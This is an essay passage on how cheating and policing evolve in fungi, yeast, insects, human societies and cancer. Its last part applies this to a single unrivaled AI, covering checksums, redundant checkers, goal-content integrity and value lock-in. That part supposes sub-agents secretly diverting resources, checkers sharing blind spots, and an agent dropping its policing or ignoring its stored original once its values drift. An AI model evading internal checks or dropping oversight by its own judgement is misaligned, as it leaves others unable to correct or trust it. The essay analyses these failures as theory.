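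To check that fusion gave the cheaters their advantage, the researchers paired two of them with a nearly identical strain that they could not fuse with. The advantage was no longer significant. The cheaters did not fall behind either, even though they produced few spores when grown alone, so they may also have fed on enzymes or cell contents that leaked from their neighbours.

In the experiment by Bastiaans and colleagues, which they present as a test of relatedness, fusion also reduced competition between groups. About two million colonies competed to supply the next generation in a tube of the mutant strain. The ordinary strain fused into one colony per tube, and the researchers moved its spores to the next tube however few it made. At the level of whole colonies, the ordinary strain was therefore close to the single-group case in the Price equation.

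Cheaters took over only one of the eight lines, although the simple calculation would predict that they eventually take over every such tube. In that line their share rose from 63 per cent after 31 transfers to 100 per cent after 41. In six of the others it fell over the same period, in one case from 52 to 9 per cent.

Three of the eight lines that could not fuse contained low-yielding types at transfer 31, at frequencies of 4 to 48 per cent, and the frequencies had risen in all three by transfer 41. The researchers did not test whether these types could cheat. High relatedness clearly protected spore production for 200 generations, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether it would do so indefinitely.

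### Defective mitochondria in small populations

Mitochondria, the structures in which cells use oxygen to release energy, have their own DNA. Each cell contains many copies of this DNA, which can evolve at two levels because the copies are like members of a group and the cell is like the group. A defective copy that replicates faster than the others becomes more common within the cell, but the cell may then grow more slowly and be outcompeted by other cells.

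In 2002 Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke used baker's yeast to weaken competition between groups while leaving competition within them in place. They constructed strains whose cells contained both working mitochondrial DNA and mutant versions that destroy the ability to respire. Yeast can survive without respiration by fermenting sugar. They then followed the strains in cultures with different effective population sizes.

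The inability to respire evolved only in small populations. Selection between cells favours those that can respire in a large population, but drift can override it in a small one. Competition among the copies inside each cell continues at any population size.

Genetic drift thus contributed indirectly to the decline. It weakened selection between cells, which had limited the defective copies, and selection within cells then made those copies spread. A control experiment supports this interpretation. Mitochondrial mutations that made yeast resistant to an antibiotic showed no tendency to become more or less common in populations of any size. If small populations simply accumulated mitochondrial mutations at random, we would not expect only the defective ones to increase.

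Roundworms seem to behave similarly. *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large* tracked deletions in the mitochondrial DNA of the soil roundworm *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. In one strain, a single worm founded each generation, which removed nearly all competition between worms. Shorter mitochondrial genomes arose and quickly replaced longer defective ones. In populations of 1,000 worms of another strain, selection could eliminate the deletions. The use of different strains weakens this comparison, but the result agrees with the yeast experiment.

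These experiments most closely match a loss of rivals because they changed the strength of competition between groups. The advantage within groups is also unusually clear. A genome that has lost part of its DNA can replicate more successfully than intact genomes, and it passes the deletion on to its copies.

The advantage is not universal. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* cites a mitochondrial variant in Australian starlings that has a moderate advantage inside cells but harms the bird. In other yeast strains, selection inside the cell works against defective genomes when intact ones are present. Weaker competition between cells would be less dangerous in those strains, because selection within and between cells favours working mitochondria.

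### Why cheaters often fail to take over

Cheaters need cooperators, so their advantage often shrinks as they become common, a pattern called negative frequency dependence. *MyxoEE-1* describes cheating *Myxococcus* strains that beat cooperators at making spores while rare but lose to them above a threshold frequency. Bastiaans and colleagues found the same pattern in one of the two fungal lines they tested, where the cheater had an advantage when rare and a disadvantage when it made up 90 per cent of the mixture. The cheater had an advantage at every frequency in the other line, the only one it took over completely.

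The worked example has no such limit, because it assumes that cooperators always leave 10 per cent fewer offspring than cheaters. With negative frequency dependence, cooperation can decline without disappearing, even in a single group. But the decline may still badly damage the group. All eight fungal lines that could fuse had lost spore production by transfer 31, although each still contained cooperators.

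Experimenters can also overlook continuing competition between groups. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater* reports that mixtures of a wild strain and a descendant that could not fruit without help formed fruiting bodies with shorter stalks, which would probably disperse their spores less well. In nature this would disadvantage cheaters even when relatedness is low. In their experiment, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues collected the spores, so a tall stalk probably gave no dispersal benefit. They may therefore have weakened competition between fruiting bodies as well as lowering relatedness, and made cheating easier than it would be in soil.

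Wild amoebae are better protected against cheating because the cells in one fruiting body are usually close relatives or members of a single clone. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the researchers had found no clone that depended on cheating among more than 2,000 from the wild. They also calculated that if every colony started from a single amoeba, its descendants could divide for 100 generations or more before cheating became a serious problem, enough to build a colony as large as a blue whale.

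Starting each colony from a single cell protects cooperation by removing the inherited differences that cheaters depend on, but selection between colonies must still remove cheaters that arise by mutation. If every colony left a successor however poorly it did, a colony founded by a cheater would be replaced by another colony of cheaters. Groups can also restrain cheaters by policing them, but Brandvain and Wade show that selection within groups opposes costly policing just as it opposes other costly cooperation.

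## How policing can weaken, and what keeps it in place

Policing protects cooperation by reducing what a cheater can gain. Frank (2003) explains in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* that group members with little chance to compete against their neighbours can do better only by making the group more productive. The biologist Egbert Leigh first applied this idea to the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Each chromosome normally has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm, so a gene can leave more copies only by helping the organism have more offspring.

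Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, find similar mechanisms at every level of life. Cells silence transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Bodies destroy cells that might become cancerous. Breeding male fairy-wrens punish helpers that experimenters have prevented from helping.

Members that police spend time or energy or take risks, and members that don't police still benefit. A member that cooperates but leaves the policing to others is called a second-order free rider. The group could punish members for failing to police, but the punishers would also have to spend time or energy or take risks. Narraway (2010), in *The hidden cost of altruistic policing*, describes how social insect workers that police are less likely to lay eggs of their own.

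### When models predict that policing falls

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, modelled how policing could evolve despite this cost, and Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explained and extended the result. Without policing, an individual's fitness is

w = (z / z̄) × (1 − z̄),

where z is its competitiveness and z̄ is the average in its group. The first factor is the individual's share of the group's resources. The second is the group's output, which falls as its members compete harder.

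If an individual competes slightly harder, its relatives tend to do the same, so the group average, z̄, rises by r times as much, where r is relatedness. The individual's gain in share balances the loss of output when z̄ = 1 − r, and everyone's fitness is then r. When individuals settle at random in groups of N, r is 1/N, because each individual counts towards its own group's average. In a group of 100 strangers, competition therefore reduces fitness to 1 per cent of what it would be in a peaceful group.

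Now suppose that a rare mutant puts a small effort a into policing and gives up a fraction c × a of its own share. Its relatives tend to carry the same mutation, so its fitness becomes

r × (1 − ca) × (1 + a(1 − r)).

For small a, this exceeds r if the cost c is less than 1 − r. The cost must be below 0.5 among full siblings (r = 0.5) and below 0.75 among half siblings (r = 0.25). Policing spreads more easily among distant relatives because close relatives already restrain themselves. In this model, policing loses its advantage if relatedness or the cost of policing rises too far.

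Frank's equation also assumes that more productive groups contribute more to the next generation. Under soft selection, where every group contributes equally, costly policing would decline at any relatedness below 1.

In Brandvain and Wade's model, selection between families can favour costly policing even though selection within families opposes it. For a given amount of competition, selection between families favours policing about twice as strongly among full siblings as among half siblings. But half siblings also evolve to compete harder, which makes policing more valuable to them, so the result only seems to contradict Frank. Policing should therefore fall if competition within families subsides or if policing becomes more costly.

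Policing need not disappear completely, because Brandvain and Wade found that police and non-police can coexist in stable proportions. Where policing and competitiveness both evolve, a population may also take a very long time to reach the outcome Frank predicts. The number of generations is on the order of one divided by the square of the mutation rate, or a trillion if that rate is one in a million.

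In Frank's equation, police lose a fraction of what they would otherwise get, so they lose almost nothing once competition has ruined the group. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, questioned this assumption. When they changed the model so that police no longer lost less in a ruined group, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. They also found that large groups and stronger competition between relatives work against policing. Stronger competition between relatives comes close to a loss of competition between groups, because a group gains little from additional offspring that mostly compete with one another.

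El Mouden and colleagues found that established policing persists more readily than rare policing spreads. Policing may therefore persist in conditions where it could not have evolved. If a population loses policing under those conditions, it may not return.

Policing can also decline without collapsing. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* modelled plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria and can produce an inhibitor that limits this copying. As policing placed a greater burden on the host cells, the plasmids produced less of the inhibitor but still responded to it, and their basic rate of copying fell. The bacteria divided more slowly, but the plasmids remained under control. Cells competed with each other throughout, so the model does not show what would happen without that competition.

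A group's policing may also depend on only some of its members. When Frank let resources vary in his model, stronger individuals put their surplus into policing and weaker ones contributed little or nothing. In one example with a policing cost of 0.1, the half of the group with 7.5 per cent more resources than average did twice the average amount of policing, and the half with 7.5 per cent less did none.

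### Why successful policing can undermine itself

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, pointed out that a cooperator bears the cost of cooperating however many others cheat, but a punisher bears the cost of punishing only when there is somebody to punish. When successful policing makes cheaters rare, both the benefit and the cost of policing shrink.

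Suppose that policing reduces its carriers' offspring each generation by a fraction s, equal to 0.1 times the share of cheaters, with no compensating benefit. For police to fall from 99 per cent of the group to 50 per cent, their ratio to non-police must fall from 99:1 to 1:1, which takes about ln(99) / s generations.

| Share of cheaters | Cost of policing per generation | Generations for police to fall from 99 to 50 per cent |
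|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 90 |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 460 |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 4,600 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 46,000 |

When cheating is even rarer, drift begins to matter as much as selection. If there are no cheaters, policing doesn't reduce fitness in this example, and only random damage can weaken it.

In the table, the share of cheaters stays constant. In practice, cheaters are likely to multiply as police become scarce, so police lose more fitness by policing and decline faster. Suppose that cheaters make up 1 per cent of the group when everyone polices, 2 per cent when half do and 10 per cent when a tenth do. Police then take about 3,900 generations to fall from 99 to 50 per cent, but only about 680 more to fall to 1 per cent. If cheaters stayed at 1 per cent, the second stage would take 4,600 generations. For most of the decline, therefore,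 cheating is still rare and the group appears healthy.

Policing disappears much faster if it lowers fitness even when nobody cheats. If keeping watch lowers fitness by a constant 1 per cent, the total reduction with 1 per cent cheaters is 1.1 per cent, and the first stage takes about 420 generations instead of 4,600.

Boyd and colleagues argued that policing could survive because it puts police at only a slight disadvantage within their group, which fairly weak competition between groups can offset. In a single group, even a slight disadvantage eventually eliminates police, unless policing also benefits them personally or drift overrides selection.

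An experiment with people shows how policing can become rare without cooperation failing. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* followed successive generations of players who could contribute money and pay to punish one another. When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high, although in one series players rarely punished after eight generations. When it cost 5 cents, contributions had fallen fairly low after nine generations. The threat of cheap punishment may therefore be enough to maintain cooperation, even if people seldom carry it out.

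People could also abandon policing because they no longer see the need for it. In an article about game-theory models, Nature (2010) suggested that a long period of cooperation might erode belief in costly policing and let cheaters take over. That would require no genetic change and could happen within a generation, but the article did not report an observed case.

### The paradox of robustness

Effective policing can also weaken the traits it protects. Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, argues that a mechanism which protects an organism against errors relaxes selection on whatever it protects. Once a protective layer compensates for a poor component, selection may favour a component that needs fewer resources but performs worse. Harmful mutations in the component also accumulate more easily, but Frank expects the saving in resources to matter more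 because mutation is usually a weak force. New protective layers may then evolve, and the cycle repeats. He calls this the paradox of robustness, because better protection of the whole organism leads to worse parts.

His main example is a receptor that must respond to one kind of molecule and not to similar ones. The wrong molecules fall off faster, and δ measures how much faster. If the receptor signals only after a time τ, most of the wrong molecules will already have fallen off. When both kinds bind equally often, the ratio of correct to false signals is e^(δτ).

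A δ of 2 with a delay of 1 gives about seven correct signals for each false one, and so does a δ of 1 with a delay of 2. A less discriminating receptor can therefore be just as accurate with the longer delay, but the share of correct molecules that produce a signal falls from 37 to 14 per cent.

*Evolution of Robustness and Cellular Stochasticity of Gene Expression* extends the argument to systems that combine the output of many components. These systems depend less on any one component, so each can come to use fewer resources and work less reliably. Both arguments are theoretical and don't establish how often this happens in living organisms.

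In Frank's model of policing, the protected trait is self-restraint. As policing approaches its maximum, competitiveness rises towards

(1 − r) / (r(1 − c)).

For half siblings with a policing cost of 0.1, the average level of competition (z̄) is about 3.3, compared with 0.75 in a group that has never had policing. If policing then stopped suddenly, the group's output (1 − z̄) would be negative, so the group could not survive. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish that explodes when brought to the surface. The danger is smaller if competing is itself costly. In an extended version of the model, individuals tend to compete less once policing is strong enough to make most of the effort useless.

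The paradox predicts that self-restraint will decay while policing remains. As self-restraint decays, groups depend more on policing, which strengthens the between-group selection that maintains it. A group without rivals would depend on policing just as much, but would not be under this selection.

### Bees and wasps that eat one another's eggs

In many bees, ants and wasps, workers cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg leaves more room for the queen's sons, and whether her own genes benefit depends on how many males the queen has mated with. By the usual measure, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is

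1/8 + 1/(4n),

where n is the number of the queen's mates, if they father equal shares of the workers. This is 0.375 for one mate, 0.25 for two and 0.15 for ten. If the queen has mated more than twice, a worker therefore gains by replacing other workers' sons with the queen's. This gain does not require her colony to produce more offspring than its neighbours.

Honeybee queens mate tens of times, and Ågren and colleagues describe honeybee colonies as among the most conflict-free societies known. Brandvain and Wade cite wasp data showing that policing is most intense where relatedness is lowest. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared worker reproduction and policing across social bees, ants and wasps, and found support for the relatedness theory. Comparisons between species show where policing occurs, but not how fast a species loses it when conditions change.

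Policing sometimes fails even in honeybees. In rare "anarchistic" colonies, many workers lay eggs although a queen is present, and many of their sons survive. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000) found that other bees were slow to remove the eggs of anarchistic workers. At least part of the failure therefore comes from workers laying eggs that escape removal, which can happen even if policing itself has not weakened.

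### Police in human societies

In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) tested the theory on Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police forces under the same federal criminal code. As a stand-in for relatedness, he calculated a similarity index that was higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller share of foreigners.

In 2009, Swiss cantons whose residents were more alike had less crime, controlling for spending on police (a correlation of −0.81). They also spent less per person on policing (−0.54), though this correlation leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in spending unexplained. For example, Uri and Obwalden have populations of almost the same size, and Uri has a smaller share of foreigners, but Uri spent about 600 francs per person and Obwalden spent 230.

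Cantons that spent more on police had more crime, probably because crime leads governments to spend more. Kümmerli therefore compared changes in spending and crime between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell by an average of 3.6 offences per 1,000 people in the 16 cantons that increased spending, and rose by an average of 1.8 in the six that reduced it.

Kümmerli cautions that correlations cannot establish causes. City life could explain much of the pattern, since large cities have many foreigners and also attract commuters and visitors, who add to the number of crimes but are not counted as residents. The study also did not measure competition between cantons, so it cannot show whether policing depends on it.

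Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that when groups competed, players were more willing to punish group members who failed to contribute than when there was only one group. Competition did not affect how much they punished members who had contributed. This fits the idea that people police less when they have no rivals, but the players were responding to the rules of a game, so the experiment does not show that policing would continue to decay over generations.

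### Cancer as a failure of policing

A body is a group of cells, and a cancer is a lineage of cells that multiplies at the expense of the rest. Animals have several defences against it. Damaged cells often kill themselves or turn into types that no longer divide, tissues can push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system attacks tumours. Elephants have many more cells than humans but die of cancer less often. Ågren and colleagues suggest this may be because elephants have extra copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps stop tumours, and because their cells kill themselves more readily after DNA damage.

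Competition between bodies maintains these defences, but its effect weakens with age. Suppose that a mutation causes fatal cancer in 1 per cent of its carriers. If the cancer strikes after they have had half of their offspring, the mutation reduces carriers' average reproduction by 0.5 per cent. If it strikes after they have had 99.9 per cent, the reduction is 0.001 per cent, about the level at which drift matters as much as selection in a population of 100,000. A defence that fails late in life can also spread because it uses fewer resources early on.

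Old age therefore resembles a loss of rivals in that cells continue to compete inside the body, but the body's survival has little further effect on how many descendants it leaves. Cancer becomes much more common in old age, but this is not clear evidence of weaker policing. Cells accumulate mutations throughout life, so cancer would become more common even if the defences stayed equally strong.

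Tasmanian devils show how a lack of genetic variation can leave a defence ineffective. A contagious facial cancer spreads among them, apparently because they vary so little in the immune genes that help a body recognise foreign tissue. Genetic drift in a small population could have caused this lack of variation. The devils now seem to be evolving resistance, as expected while they still compete to survive and reproduce.

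### How much policing depends on competition between groups

There is very little direct evidence that policing decays because competition between groups has weakened. The models predict this decay for policing that is costly to the individual, but the studies of insects and Swiss cantons mainly relate policing to relatedness. The yeast experiments weakened competition between cells, but they measured the spread of defective mitochondria, not the loss of a policing system. Rebers and Koopmans' experiment on people comes closest, but it concerns short-term choices.

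Policing systems sometimes fail in nature. The plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one class of transposable elements. According to Ågren and colleagues, its genome now contains more DNA from such elements than related species have in their entire genomes. This shows how much damage the loss of policing can do, but not that weaker competition between plants caused the loss.

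Policing can survive without competition between groups if it benefits those who do it. According to the review *Punishment*, the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker defined punishment as an act in which the punisher accepts a temporary loss but gains overall, because the target then cooperates more with the punisher. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that even modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation without selection between groups.

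Experiments give some support to this view. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) compared the theory that punishment evolved for personal gain with the theory that it evolved to uphold group norms. Where their predictions differed, participants behaved as the personal-gain theory predicted. But personal gain may not explain all punishment. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* cites evidence that people will pay to punish strangers in anonymous, one-off encounters, where they have nothing material to gain.

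Some insect policing may have begun as ordinary competition, since a worker that destroys another's eggs removes rivals to her own. Powerful individuals often have the most to gain from policing. If a subordinate banded mongoose breeds when the dominant females do not, her pups are likely to be killed. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, propose that human rules likewise reflect each party's power to enforce them. Such policing could last indefinitely in a group without rivals, but it would protect the enforcers' interests even where these conflict with the group's.

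## Whether exact copying and self-checking could stop the decay in an AI

Animals pass on their policing mechanisms through genes that mutate, whereas an AI could pass on its mechanisms as a digital file, compare each copy with the original and replace any that differ. Whether this would preserve the cohesion mechanisms of an unrivaled agent depends on what kinds of change threaten them.

If we treat the agent as a population of one and ignore any competition among its parts, every heritable change becomes fixed at once, and selection among agents cannot remove it. In a population of a million, a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by 10 per cent almost always dies out, whereas a change that makes a single agent 10 per cent worse at its work stays until something detects and reverses it.

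The rate of decay equals the rate of uncorrected change. Suppose random changes disable each component of a policing system once every 1,000 years on average. Without repairs, half of the components would fail within about 690 years. If the agent reverses 99.9 per cent of the changes, losing half takes about 690,000 years, and if it reverses all but one in a million, about 690 million years.

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Price equation to list the conditions for strong selection. Individuals must differ substantially in both the trait and their fitness, and the two must remain correlated over many generations. Inheritance must be accurate, new variation must keep appearing, and births must be frequent. A single agent that rarely replaces itself meets few of these conditions. Selection among agents would therefore neither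 remove its policing, which uses resources, nor repair it if it decayed.

### Copying errors

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training, occupies 1.6 × 10^13 bits at 16 bits per parameter. Assuming that copying gets one bit in 10^15 wrong, about one copy in 62 would have an error, and a chain of 1,000 successive copies would accumulate about 16 errors.

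A checksum, a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents, can catch nearly all copying errors. A 256-bit checksum has about 10^77 possible values, so a randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of producing the same value as the original. If the values differ, the agent can discard the copy and make another. Even if it made a trillion copies every second for a trillion years, the chance of an undetected error would be about 4 in 10^48.

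Human reproduction is far less accurate. In *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*, Noyes, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared 73 children with their parents and found an average of 95 new mutations per child. In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) used methods that covered more of the repetitive DNA and found 98 to 206 per child in one large family. A DNA letter can hold two bits, so the model's parameters are equivalent to 8 trillion letters. Noyes and colleagues measured about 1.3 single-letter changes per 100 million letters in eggs and sperm. At that rate, one copy of the model would contain roughly 100,000 errors.

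However, human DNA is copied more than once per generation. Noyes and colleagues found about 1.3 additional mutations for each year of the father's age. Stored files deteriorate too, so an agent would have to reread and repair them regularly. With three copies in different places, it could restore each bit to the value that at least two of them share. If each copy independently has a one in 10^15 chance of being wrong at a given bit, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10^30.

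These tiny probabilities assume that the checking program works. If there is a one in a billion chance that it is broken and approves every file, the chance of an undetected error is about 1.6 in 100 billion per copy. That is still very small, but it is about 10^68 times the chance with a working checker. In practice, the reliability of the checker matters much more than the length of the checksum.

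A machine built from an exact copy of a file can also still have faults. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle (2004), cites a robot arm with a construction error that makes it likely to build other arms with the same error. The fault spreads even though the blueprint never changes. To catch it, the agent would have to inspect the arms as well as the files.

### Why an agent might preserve its policing

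An agent needs a reason to spend resources on this checking. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any advanced AI would have one because it would protect its utility function, a numerical ranking of how desirable different outcomes are. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, its future actions would defeat its current goal, so it has a reason to guard against such changes.

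Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. Policing is normally a subgoal, so an agent whose final goals never changed could still abandon it after judging that it no longer served those goals.

Unlike natural selection, such a judgement can take account of future dangers. Suppose policing uses 1 per cent of the agent's yearly output, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an emergency that only policing could contain. Policing is then worth keeping if the emergency would destroy more than 100 years' output. Now suppose a defence reduces fitness by 1 per cent in a population of 100,000 animals with one generation a year. Once established, a mutation that removes the defence needs only about 2,300 years to spread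 to every animal, so the defence would usually be gone before the first emergency.

Omohundro argues that evolution and economic competition put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would consider every possible weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never expects to meet a bookmaker may gain little by correcting them. An agent without rivals has fewer potential exploiters, although its own parts might still exploit its mistakes.

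Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that an agent might delete part of its utility function if storing that part used more resources than its rare use justified. Omohundro thinks this is probably unlikely. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an agent gives up intelligence it no longer needs. He compares it to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a general rule that an agent should move resources between its subsystems until adding a little more to any of them would do the same amount of good. By this rule, an agent would cut policing whenever it believed the resources would do more good elsewhere.

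The agent could underestimate the danger. If it puts the yearly chance of an emergency at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, policing will seem worthwhile only if an emergency would destroy 100,000 years' output. This mistake is easier to make after a million years without an emergency, because the agent may conclude that the danger is tiny when policing has in fact kept it away. A careful agent could test whether policing is still needed by switching it off in an isolated copy of one of its divisions.

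Plentiful resources would also make it easier to maintain policing that may never be needed. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep using spare resources to check its count, as long as it had no better use for them. He also expects that a superintelligence could use surplus resources for backups and defences. Without rivals, it would not fall behind by doing so.

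Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most ambitious case for stability in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could let an institution pursue the same values for millions of years or longer. Error correction would preserve a detailed record of those values. The institution could also store exact copies of the minds that first understood them, and consult or restore these copies if later versions seemed to have changed.

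### Changes that exact copying does not prevent

A stored copy preserves an agent's original state, but an agent that runs a planet will have to learn, redesign itself and deal with conditions its builders never saw. Comparing its current files with the copy can show that learning or redesign has changed something, but not whether the change is an improvement.

| Source of change | Example in a policing system | What comparing files reveals |
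|---|---|---|
| Random error | A flipped bit disables an inspection rule | The fault, which the agent can reverse |
| Learning | An inspector learns to ignore alarms that have usually been false | A difference that may be good or bad |
| Self-modification | A faster inspection program misses a rare form of theft | A difference that may be good or bad |
| New surroundings | Sub-agents find a way to divert resources that the rules don't cover | Nothing, because the rules are unchanged |

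Only the flipped bit is a random error, and existing methods can make such errors extremely rare. The other changes require judgement about which policing the agent needs and whether a new version provides it. Much of the dispute over stability is about how reliable that judgement would be.

Engineers could prevent some of these changes by restricting what a machine can do. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes several safeguards for self-replicating machines. Error-correcting codes would stop the machines from evolving. They wouldn't stop the machines from learning while they operate, but fixed neural weights would.

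Fixing all of an agent's weights would stop it from learning by updating them, which could be a serious handicap over thousands of years. It would not guarantee stable behaviour either, because an unchanged program can behave differently in a new environment. Similarly, the first tetras to enter a dark cave stopped schooling before any of their genes had changed.

Learning would be safer if the agent could keep its goals in a separate file and update only its knowledge. Present neural networks don't have this clean division, so training one ability can alter other behaviour. With a separate file, the agent would still have to interpret its goals. Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to translate them when it changes its basic account of what exists. For example, a rule that protects "each sub-agent's share of memory" becomes unclear if a new design has no separate sub-agents, and an exact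 copy of the rule doesn't determine how to translate it.

The agent could ask a stored copy of the original to judge the new version, since an agent whose values have changed would judge the change by its new values and might approve it. But the original might not understand the new design, and a version that has changed for the worse might stop consulting it. Restoring the original would remove the harmful changes along with everything useful the agent had learned since.

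A similar problem arises in debates about human culture. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is bad, since selection normally replaces cultures with better-adapted ones. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it. A commenter instead saw the danger as a loss of function that would leave a culture less able to achieve whatever it values. An AI would probably find a loss of function easier to notice, because its work would get worse by its own standards. A gradual change in those standards might not look like a failure.

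### Whether large systems rot

Hanson argues that many large systems become less able to adapt as they age, which he calls rot. Rot does not depend on copying errors. *Will World Government Rot?* explains that programmers keep altering software to add features and to suit new hardware and customers. These changes tend to be haphazard, and they connect parts that used to be separate, which makes each further change more expensive. Programmers can restore some flexibility by reorganising the code, but they almost always end up rewriting a large system from scratch.

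Every bit of such a program may be exactly as its programmers left it. Error correction would preserve the tangled version as faithfully as the original. Law can also become this complex and hard to change, and the emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law was a similar reorganisation.

Hanson's evidence from firms is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, which he interprets as rot, but their risk of dying does not seem to depend on their age. Slower growth could also mean that a firm has reached most of its potential customers. Hanson notes that industries dominated by a few firms innovate much less. Such industries are closer to the case of an agent without rivals, but a firm can stop innovating and still keep its employees working together, so this is weak evidence about cohesion.

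States provide better data on survival. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Scheffer and colleagues (2023), found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so that a few states lasted for millennia. The study covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The pattern differs from human ageing, in which the risk of death doubles about every six or seven years. The website Resilience reports that the researchers found the same rise and plateau in both databases they used.

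The rise in risk is fairly good evidence that states become more fragile with age. If some had simply been weaker from the start, those would have ended first and the average risk among survivors would have fallen over time. This sorting might help explain why the risk stopped rising after two centuries, since the surviving states may have been unusually robust.

But these states had rivals. Scheffer and colleagues list conquest among the immediate causes of their end, along with coups, earthquakes and droughts. Tim Kohler, a co-author, told Washington State University that outside shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Competition evidently did not keep states from becoming fragile, and it may have ended many that were already declining. The data cannot show whether a state without rivals would decay faster, or decay at the same rate but survive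 longer in poor condition.

Hanson doesn't think rot is universal. Life on Earth as a whole keeps accumulating innovations, and he suggests that a few species adapted to varied and changing environments stay flexible while more specialised ones slowly rot. He also asks whether world government could avoid rot by staying very simple and modular, with few connections between its parts. An AI might do the same, or it might write a replacement for itself whenever its design became too tangled. Cheap programming labour would make this easier than it is for human organisations, but the AI would still have to judge whether the replacement had the same goals and whether its policing worked.

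*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* applies Hanson's concern about culture to AI. Hanson thinks the cultures of digital minds would naturally drift about as much as ours do, relative to their overall rate of change, if these minds shared our mix of caution about change and admiration for cultural activists. That overall rate could be much faster than ours, since their economy might double every few months or faster. If everything happened 100 times faster, a culture that would take three centuries to lose a useful norm at a human pace might lose it in three years.

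In that essay, Hanson thinks digital minds may still escape the problem because they would face stronger selection. They could multiply faster than their economy grew, which would push wages down to subsistence and expose badly adapted cultures to poverty, disease and war. This selection requires many competing cultures, so it would not help an agent that had suppressed all competition. That agent would have to rely on exact records and deliberate correction. Its minds also might not inherit human attitudes to change, in which case Hanson's reason for expecting similar drift would be much weaker.

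### When the checker has the same fault

Deliberate correction depends on a controller that can itself go wrong. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* describes the resulting regress, in which each controller needs another to correct its errors. It also offers the reply that redundancy could make the controller immutable. Several copies could check one another, without needing a final, infallible controller.

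Majority voting among copies works well if the copies fail independently. Suppose an agent has five checkers, each of which wrongly approves a harmful change 1 per cent of the time, and follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, at least three will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But if a tenth of each checker's mistakes come from a fault that all five share, the majority will be wrong about once in 1,000 cases. Adding more checkers with the same fault cannot reduce the error below this rate.

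Random damage to files stored in different places is often close to independent. Exact copies of an inspector are less likely to make independent errors of judgement, because they have the same training and the same blind spots. Exact copying prevents differences caused by damage, but it also reproduces any mistake in the original design.

A shared mistake can keep an agent from finding the evidence against it. If the agent believes that a certain kind of sub-agent is harmless, it may never inspect that kind and so never discover that those sub-agents are diverting resources. Its records will then seem to confirm the belief. The agent may also dismiss the most useful proposals for better checks because of the same mistake.

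The agent could reduce this risk by building checkers with different designs, training them on different data and rewarding them for finding problems that the others miss. It could also inspect some sub-agents at random, whatever it believed about them. If 10,000 of its million sub-agents were secretly diverting resources, inspecting one in 1,000 at random would include about ten of them, though at least one inspector would still have to recognise what they were doing.

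A single agent would have some advantages in this search. Independent organisations often repeat one another's work or forget earlier failures, whereas a central agent could keep a complete record and assign each checker something new to examine. It could also reserve some effort for ideas that seemed unpromising, in case it had misjudged them. With enough computing power, it might explore more possibilities than a group of rivals would.

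Making the checkers independent is harder. Rival states can keep disagreeing because none of them controls the others. Inside a single agent, the centre could overrule or shut down any checker it thought was wrong, including one that was right. To benefit from disagreement, it would have to give some checkers resources and protection even when it thought they were wrong. Those checkers would help guard against shared mistakes, but if they could also develop their own goals, they might threaten the agent's cohesion.

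## Competition among the parts of a single AI

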